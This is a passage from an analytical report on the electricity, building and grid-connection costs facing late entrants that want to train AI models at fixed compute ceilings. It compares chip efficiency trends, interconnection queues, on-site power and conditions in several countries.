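With a 26% efficiency gain and flat prices, the floor falls by nine-tenths, from $17 million to under $2 million for the run's power and buildings, even as the non-chip share of the cost doubles. The share alone is therefore a poor guide to whether power is becoming the main obstacle.

Buildings and power are more likely to take up a growing share of training costs if their prices rise. If they get 4% more expensive each year and chip price-performance improves by 40% a year, energy efficiency has to improve by about 46% a year to keep the share constant.

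The floor itself would rise only if the price of buildings and power went up faster than efficiency, which means by more than 26% a year even on the slowest estimate of efficiency gains. The 13% increase that Al Bayan reported for North America and Europe in 2026 would still leave the floor falling by about 10% a year. Singapore's 22.7% increase would nearly cancel the efficiency gain, but no country is likely to sustain that rate for a decade.

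The 52% case is the least plausible of the three cases that assume improvement, or at least the hardest to sustain. Developers can switch to 8-bit training only once, and the switch makes a chip faster as well as more efficient, so it would also improve price-performance and leave the share about the same.

Using the headline rates of 49% and 34% instead gives totals of $10.7 million in 2031 and $1.8 million in 2036. The shares are 37% and 50%, the same as in the 26% case with flat prices, because the ratio between the two rates is almost the same in both cases.

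Two things could keep costs above these projections. One is that smaller sites lose bulk discounts. With efficiency improving by 26% a year, a 90-day run that needs 32 MW of IT power today would need about 10 MW in 2031 and 3 MW in 2036. Nobody builds a campus for 3 MW, so an entrant would rent space instead. McKinsey puts rent for large tenants at $150–200 per kW a month, but a small tenant would pay the $200–380 quoted earlier. That is $2.40–4.56 per watt a year, compared with $1.56 for a large owner. If the rent excludes electricity, the 2036 floor would be $2.4–4.1 million instead of $1.7 million. An entrant could avoid some of this extra cost by sharing a large site.

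Better chips don't always mean lower prices for people who rent them. Epoch AI reports that the rental price of a chip-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 because demand grew faster than supply. A late entrant renting chips that year would not have benefited from the improvement in price-performance. The increase went to the chips' owners, though, and isn't evidence about the cost of power and buildings.

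### When free chips are too expensive

The floor matters most to an entrant that buys old or inefficient chips at a discount. It spends less on hardware but misses the efficiency gain that would have lowered the floor.

Take the extreme case, in which the old chips cost nothing. Let r be the number of times more efficient the new chips are. To match one watt of new chips, the entrant has to house and power r watts of old ones, at a cost of r × (F + E). The new chips cost S + F + E. Free chips are therefore the more expensive choice when

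F + E > S / (r − 1)

For H100s compared with B200s, r is 1.59. The 10²⁶ run would cost about $27 million on free H100s and $66.5 million on new B200s. With the building cost held at $1.56, electricity would have to reach $1.27 per kWh, about 15 times the American average, before new B200s became the cheaper option.

The advantage disappears quickly as the chips get older. The table assumes that efficiency improves by 34% a year, as Pilz and colleagues measured.

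| Old chips | New chips' efficiency advantage | Electricity price above which free old chips cost more |
|---|---|---|
| H100, against B200 | 1.59 times | $1.27 per kWh |
| 3 years behind | 2.4 times | 41¢ |
| 4 years behind | 3.2 times | 18¢ |
| 5 years behind | 4.3 times | 4.5¢ |
| 6 years behind | 5.8 times | none; the building alone makes them more expensive |

At London's estimated electricity price of 21 cents per kilowatt-hour, chips four years behind aren't worth using even if they're free. At the average American price, the cutoff is about four and a half years, or nearly six if efficiency improves by only 26% a year. In both countries, free older chips cost more to use than new ones once r, the ratio of new to old chip efficiency, exceeds one divided by the non-chip share of costs. This limit is 3.9 at American prices. If the non-chip share reaches 50%, the limit drops to 2, and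 free chips only three years behind wouldn't be worth using even at the slower rate of improvement.

An entrant that already has an empty building with enough power can ignore F. Free chips then stay competitive until new ones are nearly 12 times more efficient, which takes about eight years if efficiency improves by 34% a year. A government with a disused data center or aluminum smelter might be in this position, although a smelter would still need cooling and much of the electrical equipment.

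Used chips aren't free, but the same arithmetic gives the most an entrant should pay for them. If the H100s were free, completing the run on 32,500 of them would save about $40 million in hardware and running costs compared with B200s. That saving justifies paying up to about $12,000 for each H100, including its share of the server and network, if the chips have three years of useful life left. New H100s have sold for around $30,000 without the server.

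Less efficient chips may not be cheaper to buy. ChinaTalk estimates that a 400 MW data center in China could hold just under 3,300 groups of 72 H200s, at a cost of more than $13.8 billion, or about $58,000 per chip with its server. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same speed at 16-bit arithmetic, so a 10²⁶ FLOP run at that price would cost about $138 million, roughly twice as much as on B200s at American prices. ChinaTalk based the price on Nvidia's complete server systems, and large buyers probably assemble their own for less.

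The penalty is smaller for a recent chip that Nvidia has cut down to satisfy export rules. The think tank IFP estimated that a training cluster built with the B30A, a version of the B300 intended for China, would cost about 20% more than a B300 cluster with the same peak speed and memory bandwidth. It expected that state subsidies could easily cover the difference.

### Where weaker chips make it pay to build

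The best location for a data center depends partly on which chips go into it. McKinsey compared five countries without counting the chips and found China the cheapest and London the most expensive. That is the right comparison for a company that only rents out space.

Hardware is most of the cost for a company that also owns the chips, and the weaker chips available in China can cancel out the country's cost advantage. McKinsey finds that these chips use more power per rack and do less computing, so operators need more racks for the same amount of computing. This raises the cost per token by 30–35% compared with sites that have leading chips.

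The figure covers the cost of running models as well as training them, so it can't be converted directly to dollars per FLOP. But McKinsey's prices per MWh can be used to compare non-chip costs. Power and buildings cost 1.9 times as much in London as in Beijing or Shanghai. If the chips at the Chinese site use 1.9 times as much electricity per FLOP as those in London, the non-chip cost of a run is the same in both places. If they use more than that, London is cheaper on power and buildings per FLOP, despite having the most expensive electricity in the comparison.

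Cheap electricity also saves more money for owners of less efficient chips. By the formula above, moving a 10²⁶ run from London to an average American site saves about $7 million in electricity on B200s and $11 million on H100s. An entrant with older chips therefore has a stronger reason than one with the latest chips to build where power is cheapest, rather than near its engineers or customers.

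### How far efficiency can go

The projections assume that chips keep improving for ten years, which physics seems to permit. Ho and colleagues estimated the limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in almost all current processors. They considered two ways in which a chip turns electricity into heat:

- Transistors use energy each time they switch. The minimum follows from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing a bit of information always releases a small amount of heat. A practical transistor needs 10 to 100 times that minimum to work reliably. Ho and colleagues allowed for 30 to 3,000 switches in each 4-bit operation.
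- Wires use energy whenever a signal charges them. The amount depends on their length, their capacitance (how much charge they hold per volt) and the square of the voltage. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts, and the estimate allows for 0.1 to 0.6.

They also considered leakage, the current that escapes through transistors when they aren't switching, and found it too small to matter with modern designs.

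Since nobody knows the right values, the paper samples thousands of random combinations from these ranges. Its central estimate is 4.7×10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit multiplication takes roughly 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so this corresponds to about 2.9×10¹⁴ FLOP per joule at 16 bits. The H100 chip achieves 1.4×10¹², so efficiency could improve 207-fold. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, and EPRI summarizes the range as a 50- to 1,000-fold improvement.

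The B200 has already achieved some of that improvement, leaving a factor of about 130. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips would reach the limit in 14 or 15 years, and at 26% in about 21. EPRI uses the pessimistic end of the range, a 50-fold improvement over the H100, and still finds 10 to 15 years of progress at 30–50% a year. It adds that improvement could slow well before then, as it did around 2000, when the doubling time for computers' energy efficiency lengthened from about 1.6 years to 2.6.

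If the whole site became 130 times more efficient and non-chip prices stayed flat, the floor for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be about $130,000. At the ends of EPRI's range, it would be roughly $540,000 and $27,000. The floor would be permanent for this kind of chip, since further cuts in chip prices couldn't lower it, but almost any state or firm could afford it.

But the estimate applies only to the processor, and the chips use about 41% of a data center's power. If everything else at the site kept using as much power per FLOP as it does now, even perfect chips would lower the floor only to about $10 million, or to about $7 million if cooling and electrical losses shrank in proportion to IT power. So far, the other equipment's power use per FLOP has fallen about as fast as the chips'. An H100 server is rated at 1.8 times the power of its chips, and a B200-generation rack at about 1.7 times.

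Other technologies could go past the CMOS limit. Ho and colleagues left out analog, optical and reversible computing. Reversible circuits recover most of the energy they use instead of releasing it as heat, but Ho and colleagues consider them very hard to build with today's transistors.

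## How long it takes to get power, and whether power is now the shortage

The costs calculated so far assume that a developer with enough money can get the megawatts it wants. In practice, a utility may take years to connect a large site, and offering more money often doesn't speed this up. Grid operators keep separate queues for large users, such as data centers and factories, that want to draw power from the grid and for power plants that want to supply it. People often quote the power plants' waiting time as if it applied to data centers.

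### Applying for a grid connection

A developer starts by asking the local utility or grid operator for a connection of a certain size at a certain place. Every major American grid then follows roughly the same steps, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*:

1. Engineers simulate the grid at its busiest, with the new site added. If a line or transformer would overload, they work out which upgrades the grid needs and what they would cost.
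2. The developer sees the estimate and decides whether to continue.
3. The engineers design the physical connection and give the developer a second price.
4. If the developer accepts, it signs a connection agreement, and the utility orders equipment and builds the upgrades.
5. The utility switches on the supply, and the first chips start work. Phillips-Robins and colleagues allow another year for a 100 MW site to reach full capacity.

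The studies take so long partly because there are so many requests. Applying has traditionally cost very little, and operators handle requests in order of arrival. Developers therefore apply before they have customers, and some apply in several places for the same project. In October 2025, data centers were asking for 143.5 GW from ERCOT, the operator of the main Texas grid. By August 2026 ERCOT had requests for 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centers, as Casper (2026) reports in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*. Texas has never used more than 91 GW at once. Developers can't build all of these projects, but the engineers don't know which requests they can leave out of their studies.

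Withdrawals cause further delay because each study assumes that earlier projects will go ahead and pay for their upgrades. When one drops out, engineers may have to redo the studies for the projects behind it. In an extreme case, a restudy raised a wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating. Operators increasingly study projects in groups, which makes a single withdrawal less disruptive and lets several developers share the cost of a large upgrade.

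Planners' cautious assumptions add to the list of upgrades. In *Power Access for AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Arushi Sharma Frank writes that planners assume every large user will draw its full load at the same time. They may even count a data center's own generators and batteries as an extra burden on the grid. She wants utilities to give earlier connections to sites that agree to cut their demand at busy times and can prove that they will. Sharma Frank advises Emerald AI and other companies that work on flexible data centers, so she has a commercial interest in this proposal.

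The longest wait may come after the developer signs the agreement. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that large transformers take more than two years on average to arrive in North America, and sometimes as many as five. Before the pandemic they took about a year. Manufacturers build each one to order, and the United States imports most of them. A remote site may also need a new transmission line, and American companies built only 700 miles of line a year from 2017 to 2021, down from 2,000 a year from 2012 to 2016.

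Connection dates slip even when a project has a firm promise of power. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a typical case in which a utility offers 500 MW by 2027 and later changes the date to 2029 because it can't get transformers or high-voltage circuit breakers sooner.

### Why power plants have a separate queue

The median American power plant that connected to the grid in 2023 had waited 55 months, according to Works in Progress, compared with less than 20 months in 2005. Data centers typically wait less, one to three years in the United States, though CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* puts the wait in Northern Virginia, the busiest market, at up to seven years.

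The queue for power plants still affects data centers indirectly, because a utility can't safely promise power to new customers if the region has too few plants. Shortening the queue wouldn't be enough to get the plants built. In PJM, the largest American grid, which runs from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina, about 57 GW of proposed plants have been studied, and their developers have received or signed an agreement. But since 2020 developers have abandoned about 24 GW of plants after signing agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas plants. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues mostly blame refused permits, late equipment and a lack of financing.

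Gas plants are also taking longer to build. The turbines and the transformers that connect them to the grid now take three to four years to arrive, about twice as long as they used to. A new gas plant therefore takes at least four years from planning to operation. The most efficient kind, which uses the turbine's waste heat to drive a second turbine, can take six years.

### Generating power on site

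A developer that makes its own power can skip the grid study. It still has to order generators, get an air-pollution permit, connect to a gas pipeline, and install and test the equipment. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that getting on-site power takes one to two years in the United States.

Permits for gas turbines can come quickly. Crusoe, the developer of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, applied on 11 January 2025 to run ten turbines and had permission by 22 January. xAI's Memphis site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, so xAI installed more than 400 MW of turbines. It achieved its record speed there partly by starting them before it had formal air permits, which other developers can't count on doing. The site has since moved partly to grid power.

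Waiting times for generators depend on the type. Turbines of about 50 MW or more take two to three years or longer, and the manufacturer GE Vernova says it has sold out through 2028. Smaller turbines arrive sooner, and fuel cells take only three or four months but cost more. CSIS warned in 2025 that a gas plant with turbines ordered that year was unlikely to run before 2030. That is a reasonable estimate for a large plant built by a utility, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found in June 2026 that data center developers had got around the shortage more easily than many feared. The developers bought engines and fuel cells from other manufacturers, and more turbines were becoming available on the secondary market.

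On-site power suits sites that need up to a few hundred megawatts. At larger sites, reliability is harder to guarantee and few contractors have experience at that scale. Most operators expect to switch to the grid eventually, because generating their own power costs more per kWh. Some now plan to stay off the grid permanently. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Meta designed its Ohio campus never to connect to the PJM grid.

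### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model in June 2026 to estimate the cost of waiting. It values an imaginary 100 MW data center in each of ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. The site uses GB200s, which combine Nvidia's B200 chips with an ordinary processor. The model subtracts costs from income over 12 years, adds what the site would be worth afterwards, and discounts future money by about 6% a year. By this measure, the American site is worth about $10 billion. The table shows how much value it would lose in different circumstances.

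| Change | Loss in value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Three-month delay | 178 |
| Six-month delay | 353 |
| One-year delay | 543 |
| Eighteen-month delay | 877 |
| Electricity price rises by half | 221 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60% of it | 172 |
| On-site turbines cost twice as much | 168 |

Based on these figures, turbines are worth buying even at twice the usual price if they save a year, which is why developers accept expensive on-site power.

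The model discounts money by whole years, so the losses from delay don't rise smoothly. A slightly longer delay can push the chip purchase into the next year, which makes the delay look cheaper than it is.

Most of the $543 million comes from discounting. At a 6% discount rate, receiving $10 billion of value a year late costs about $566 million. The loss from delay therefore depends on the site's value, which depends on how much customers pay for computing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that the owner initially earns $10 for each GB200-hour and that customers use 70% of the available hours. The lowest advertised price they found in May 2026 without a long-term contract was $10.50.

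The ranking reverses if the starting price is low enough. In the model, 5% more revenue makes the site 8.5% more valuable. If that ratio also held for larger changes and for falls in revenue, a starting price of about $8.90 would make a year's delay cost the same as doubling the electricity price. At $7, the delay would cost around $270 million, less than the doubling.

Prices that low are quite possible. The model's starting revenue per MW is at least twice what SemiAnalysis estimated for AI cloud companies, though some of that difference is because the model starts with new chips, which earn less as they age. A government that only wants to train its own AI model wouldn't lose rental income, though it might have other reasons to hurry.

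### How long each country takes

The model's estimates of time to power are averages of two cases, one where the developer uses on-site gas until it gets a grid connection and one where it waits for the grid. For the United States, these take 18 and 30 months, so the average is 24. The table compares the averages with grid connection waits that Phillips-Robins and colleagues collected from the International Energy Agency (IEA) and local reports.

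| Place | Reported wait for a grid connection | Estimated time to power (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | up to 10 years | – |
| Germany | up to 7 years | 42 |
| Northern Virginia | up to 7 years | – |
| United Kingdom | 5–7 years | 34 |
| Kanto, Japan | more than 5 years | – |
| Spain | 3–5 years | – |
| California | 3 years | – |
| Malaysia and Italy | under 3 years | – |
| Queensland, Australia | more than 2 years | – |
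| United States as a whole | 1–3 years | 24 |
| South Korea | – | 40 |
| UAE | – | 22 |

The estimates in the last column are shorter partly because they include on-site power and assume that the developer chooses a favorable part of the country. They also start from a later point. In their main text, Phillips-Robins and colleagues count from when a project has its permits and a confirmed source of power, but in their appendix they count from the public announcement or the start of construction. Neither count includes the time spent finding a site and getting early permits.

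Estimates of how long it takes to get power can differ by years depending on the starting point. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the data center company Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a data center there. But their 39-month estimate for India's grid relies mainly on Colt projects in Mumbai and Chennai with timelines of about three and a half years.

The American estimate has the best evidence. Among 20 projects in Epoch AI's data, those with on-site power took 13 months on average and those that relied on the grid took 25. Phillips-Robins and colleagues added five months to each average because queues have grown and Epoch AI may have picked unusually fast projects. They are less confident in their estimates for the other countries. Their 22-month estimate for the UAE depends heavily on one project, Stargate UAE, which was still under construction.

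The UAE figure also leaves out the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. Without the war, a site in the UAE is worth about 3.5% more in the model than one in the United States. A short war that delayed construction by six months, raised building costs by 10% and made insurance more expensive would leave it worth 1.7% less. A longer war, with a year's delay and higher costs, would leave it worth 7.8% less and move the UAE from first to sixth place. These scenarios are rough guesses, but there is a real risk of attack because Iran has publicly threatened Stargate UAE.

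### Texas stops approving connections

Texas has been one of the quickest places in the United States to get power, but on 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's regulators to audit every data center waiting to connect to the ERCOT grid, and to approve no more until they finished. Developers must disclose their owners, tax breaks, power sources, water use and plans for limiting noise and traffic. The state will refuse to connect those that don't comply, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

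The order interrupted ERCOT's attempt to clear the queue. ERCOT had been about to study a first group of large projects together, each seeking 75 MW or more, in a process called Batch Zero. To discourage speculative requests, it required most of them to post security of $50,000 per MW by 24 July, or $5 million for a 100 MW site. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) explains that ERCOT was due to tell utilities by 7 August how it would classify each project. It missed that deadline because of the audit. Under draft state rules, a developer that gave up would get back only 20% of the security left after paying the utility's costs.

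The pause has large gaps. Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) lists three kinds of data center that it doesn't cover:

- those already under construction with an approved connection
- those that make all their own power and don't need the grid
- those in parts of Texas outside the ERCOT grid, such as El Paso

The order covers data centers of any size in the queue. ERCOT is also asking smaller users, those that want 25–75 MW, for information about their effects on local communities. It counted 157 such users in April.

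The pause could affect planning for the whole grid as well as individual projects. Walton (2026) reports that officials expect it to complicate their long-term demand forecast (*ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). Lawyers were still advising clients about the delays in November, when Furman, Zavodnick and Brum (2026) wrote *How Power Grid Delays Are Reshaping Data Center Deals*.

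A nationwide pause looks much less likely. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed one, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues don't expect it to take effect.

### Three views of the American shortage

In its 2025 paper, CSIS called electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. It distinguished a power plant's rated capacity from the power a grid can depend on when demand peaks. A solar farm may produce nothing on a winter evening, so PJM counted 1,000 MW of solar as only 130 MW of dependable capacity, compared with 950 MW for the same amount of nuclear power. America's rated capacity grew by 172 GW between 2010 and 2025. After adjustments like PJM's, CSIS found that dependable capacity hadn't grown and might have shrunk, because companies had closed coal plants and built wind and solar farms.

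CSIS concludes that the country has almost no spare capacity, so each new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of dependable supply in the same region. It also says big cloud companies couldn't get enough electricity to run the chips they already owned.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agree that the grid is running out of spare capacity, which they calculate as dependable supply minus peak demand and the reserve that grid operators keep for emergencies. By their estimate, US spare capacity was already close to zero in mid-2026 and will turn negative in 2027. They expect the grid to gain only about 15 GW of dependable supply a year, rising to 20 GW or more by 2030. Other customers will need some of that new supply. Anthropic has estimated that American AI alone will need at least 50 GW by 2028.

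But SemiAnalysis doesn't expect the shortage to stop construction. It forecasts that on-site generation will power well over half of new American data centers from 2028, mainly because developers value speed and a reliable schedule. Negative headroom means only that the reserve is smaller than the target, not that there will be blackouts. Outsiders can't easily check these forecasts because SemiAnalysis sells the data behind them. Its customers are investors and suppliers, including some who want to know how much generating equipment they can sell.

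Epoch AI researchers are more optimistic. In a December 2025 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain argue that power is "less of a bottleneck than you think." Ostrovsky gave reasons for a similar view in July 2026. American electricity supply has barely grown in decades, but neither has demand, so the slow growth doesn't prove that suppliers can't meet higher demand. And because power is cheap compared with chips, companies can pay extra for gas turbines or solar panels.

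Flexible demand could free up more capacity. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the existing grid could support another 76 GW of data centers if they cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25%, all of it at the busiest times. That is equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year. Training runs could probably withstand that, as they do other short interruptions. Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* points out that users of AI services might notice slower responses on very hot days.

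Ostrovsky admits that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. Sharma Frank says one obstacle is that utilities have no good way to check that a data center will cut its demand when it has promised to. An advisory board to the US energy secretary found that flexible demand helps but doesn't replace dependable power, according to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*.

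CSIS sees xAI's willingness to pay for expensive power from turbines in Memphis as a sign of how scarce power is, while Ostrovsky sees it as a sign that companies can get around the scarcity. Both are right about Memphis, but they disagree about whether power is still the main constraint when a company can solve the problem with money and about a year of work.

### What the evidence from 2026 supports

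The best evidence of a shortage on the grid is PJM's capacity auctions, in which PJM pays power plants to promise to be available in a future year. Works in Progress reports that the cost of the auction jumped from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in 2025. The auction for 2027–28 still fell about 6.5 GW short of PJM's target, with a reserve margin of 14.4% instead of 20%. Axios' *Future of Energy* describes a sizable gap in PJM lasting until the end of the decade.

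But those targets depend on forecasts of demand, and speculative projects make demand hard to forecast. Ostrovsky notes that some industry observers blame PJM's flawed forecasts for the recent rise in its wholesale prices. Texas also has many new data centers but relies less on forecasts when setting prices, and its prices have risen much less.

The evidence about idle chips has weakened since CSIS published its paper. Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so a delayed project may have little money tied up in them. They mention chips sitting in warehouses as a future possibility. But an absence of idle chips wouldn't prove that power is plentiful, because companies that expect to wait for power can delay ordering chips.

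The rental price of a chip-hour rose by about 30% in early 2026, which shows that working computers are scarce. A shortage of powered buildings would have this effect, but so would a shortage of chips or their memory. If only power were in short supply, chips would pile up and their makers would probably have to cut prices. Nvidia's high profit margins suggest that this hasn't happened, although Nvidia might also be able to charge high prices because it has few serious competitors.

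Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the IT power of the largest AI data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. This growth is strong evidence that power is not an absolute limit. It is weaker evidence about smaller developers, because the companies that build the largest sites have the most money and can reserve equipment years ahead.

The Texas pause fits the view that the main shortage is of grid connections. It stopped approvals in a state that had been relatively welcoming, but developers could still build with on-site power. Mondaq advised those in a hurry to consider that option.

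CSIS's claim therefore looks too strong for the United States in late 2026. New grid connections are scarce in many places and spare capacity is shrinking, but a developer with enough money can usually get power on site within about 12 to 24 months, and there isn't good evidence that power is scarcer than chips. This could change. Epoch AI itself has warned that the largest AI supercomputers might run short of power by 2030 even if companies can get the chips and money, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. A widespread ban on on-site gas, or a real shortage of small generators, would also strengthen CSIS's case.

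### How a small cost can cause a long delay

Electricity makes up only about 7% of the yearly cost of an AI data center, but the chips can't run without it. At the Epoch AI prices given earlier, a site with 100 MW of IT power pays about $59 million a year for electricity and $624 million a year for servers and networking. If the hardware sits idle for a month, the owner loses $52 million, nearly as much as a year's electricity bill. So the owner would pay far more than the normal price for power to get the site running sooner.

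For most goods, higher prices end a shortage because some buyers drop out and suppliers produce more. But utilities charge regulated prices for grid connections and mostly serve applicants in order, so a developer can't simply outbid the project ahead of it. The shortage makes developers wait longer without raising their electricity bills. Electricity's share of the cost of training AI is therefore a very poor measure of how hard electricity is to get.

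Higher spending also takes time to increase supply. Higher prices encourage manufacturers to build more transformer factories, but a factory that opens in three years doesn't help a project that needs a transformer now. On-site generation is the main exception, because a developer can pay extra to get power sooner, though the developer still has to wait for the equipment.

Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a faster queue. Developers would bid for early studies, and those with speculative projects would probably drop out or bid little. More of the scarcity would then be reflected in prices, so power would make up a larger share of a data center's cost, but the developers that needed it most could get it sooner. The auction wouldn't produce more transformers, so a late entrant with little money might wait longer than it does now.

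## Which ceilings a late entrant could power

Suppose a utility offers a late entrant 30 MW, but only after two years. The entrant can wait, or it can rent 5 MW in an existing data center now and train more slowly. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on B200s uses 62 GWh, so the first plan finishes in about 27 months and the second in 17. The length of the queue alone doesn't show whether power would stop the entrant. It has to compare finishing dates:

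months to finish = the longer of the waits for power and for chips + length of the run

The comparison takes four steps:

1. Convert the ceiling into energy, using the chips the entrant can actually get.
2. List every site it could use, including rented space, with the megawatts each offers and the months until they are available. Energy divided by power gives the length of the run.
3. Count the chips each site needs and estimate the wait for them, including any export licence.
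4. Pick the plan that finishes first. Then repeat the calculation as if a full-size site were ready today, and again as if the chips were. The bigger obstacle is the one whose removal saves more time.

A small site available now can often finish a training run sooner than a large site available later. If a full-size site would finish the run in three months, a site with a fraction f of that power takes 3/f months. The smaller site finishes first if f is greater than 3/(W + 3), where W is the wait for the full-size site in months. That threshold is 11% of the full power for a 24-month wait, and 7% for the 42-month wait estimated earlier for Germany.

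### Power and chips at four ceilings

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined peak speed of 23 million H100s. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million, equal to 880,000 H100s. The last two columns below show how long each company would take, at those rates, to make enough chips for a 90-day run at 40% utilization.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | Average power on B200s, 90 days (MW) | Average power on B200s, one year (MW) | B200s for 90 days | Nvidia production time | Huawei production time |
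|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.29 | 0.07 | 143 | 7 minutes | 3 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 29 | 7.1 | 14,300 | half a day | 2 weeks |
| 10²⁷ | 290 | 71 | 143,000 | 5 days | 4.4 months |
| 10²⁸ | 2,900 | 710 | 1.43 million | 7 weeks | 3.7 years |

Nobody would be prevented by a lack of power from training a model with 10²⁴ FLOP. EPRI puts the power used to train DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, at only about 3 MW, and that run used several times 10²⁴ FLOP. Even the 16 H100s that MIRI's treaty would let anyone keep outside monitored facilities could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in five years, drawing about 22 kW, as much as two home car chargers.

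A run at 10²⁶ needs a grid connection like a large factory's. xAI's 150 MW cluster in Memphis drew 5% of the local utility's peak demand, according to EPRI, so the run's 29 MW would be about 1% in a similar city. The chips are a tiny part of Nvidia's output, but with their servers and networking they cost about $830 million at Epoch AI's prices. An entrant that can raise that much can probably find the power, provided it doesn't insist on building its own full-size site.

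At 10²⁷, the site needs about 320 MW of IT power for a 90-day run. Several US campuses are large enough. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the campus Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest, at 1,037 MW. It puts xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824 MW. About one in five of Epoch's estimates is probably wrong by a factor of more than 1.4. Few other countries have anything similar. All of Europe's major reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle, Phillips-Robins and colleagues write, and Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major AI site that is publicly known to be running.

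A year-long run at 10²⁷ needs only 71 MW, though, which many more countries could supply. Under the speed limit in *A Narrow Path*, the same run would last over three years and average 22 MW, so power would be a minor problem.

No existing site could finish a 10²⁸ FLOP training run in 90 days on B200s, which would take 3,200 MW of IT power. The largest campus on Epoch AI's list of planned sites, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028. That would be enough power if the chips were about 1.4 times as efficient as the B200. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

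A year-long run at 10²⁸ would only just fit in any of the three largest sites now operating, and a late entrant doesn't own one. At this level, power, chips or money alone would stop nearly everyone. Building 790 MW of capacity with chips would cost about $30 billion, and all of Britain's data centers together have only 2.2 GW, according to McKinsey.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, conclude that only a handful of states could train frontier models. They note that two countries control about 90% of the computing power and that the cost of the leading edge multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. Their paper is a draft that has not been peer reviewed, but the conclusion looks right for a moving frontier. The conclusion is much weaker under a fixed ceiling, because the entrant's target stays the same while chips improve.

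### Germany, South Korea and India

For a German entrant at 10²⁶, the existing stock of buildings matters more than the grid queue. A new site would take 42 months to get power by the earlier estimate, plus three months for the run. A run in rented space would finish in eight and a half months with 10 MW, and about as soon as the new site with only 2 MW. The entrant might not find vacant space, since McKinsey describes Frankfurt as constrained and large tenants often lease capacity before it is built, but a few megawatts is a small amount to look for.

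Power becomes the main obstacle at 10²⁷. The run would take 21 months on 40 MW of rented space, and an entrant that couldn't find even 19 MW would do no worse by waiting for its own 290 MW campus. If a full-size site were ready today, the entrant could finish three months after its chips arrived, and those chips amount to only five days of Nvidia's output. It might do better to build in another country. Some developers have reportedly moved projects to Belgium because of the German backlog, and France has identified sites ready for large AI data centers.

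South Korea's companies make the advanced memory that Huawei is short of, but the country's grid would hold back a large run. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that more than half of South Korea's recent power upgrades have been late. A line meant to carry electricity from the east coast to the Seoul region is eight years behind schedule. A Korean entrant could rent capacity for a run at 10²⁶, as a German one could, but at 10²⁷ it would probably have to wait years for its own site or train abroad.

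India's record is more uneven. Colt's 100 MW data center in Mumbai took six years. If it were full of B200s, it could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in eight and a half months. An entrant that could take over a building like that would have no power problem. An entrant starting with an empty plot might need a new transmission line. Lines between Indian states typically take 30 to 36 months, and land disputes routinely add years. The same project could therefore take one year or six, depending on whether the entrant finds a finished site.

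### The Gulf

If a new 290 MW site in the UAE took the 22 months estimated earlier to be ready, it might finish a 10²⁷ run in a little over two years in total. That is probably optimistic, because the 22-month figure is for a 100 MW project in peacetime.

The supply of chips is less certain than the supply of power. The UAE depends on American export licences for chips, and a licence can take any length of time or never come. If Washington approves, power will take longer to arrive than the chips, but without approval the building will have no chips to train AI on.

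The war adds costs that matter more to an entrant with one site than to a company with twenty. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of $100 million of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold to $5 million. At that rate, insuring a $12 billion campus for a 10²⁷ run would cost about $600 million, several times the run's electricity and building costs. Insurers have also reduced the amount they will cover. The fighting disrupted Emirati ports, including Jebel Ali, and some developers have changed their rules on working in person. A government might go without insurance, but it would still need engineers and transformers to reach the site.

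### China

China has the opposite problem from Germany. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, built from Ascend 910C chips, uses about four times the power of Nvidia's GB200 rack for less than twice the speed. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) puts its power per FLOP at 2.5 times Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives 559 kW for Huawei's system and 145 kW for Nvidia's, which works out at 1.87 and 0.81 watts per trillion FLOP per second, a ratio of 2.3.

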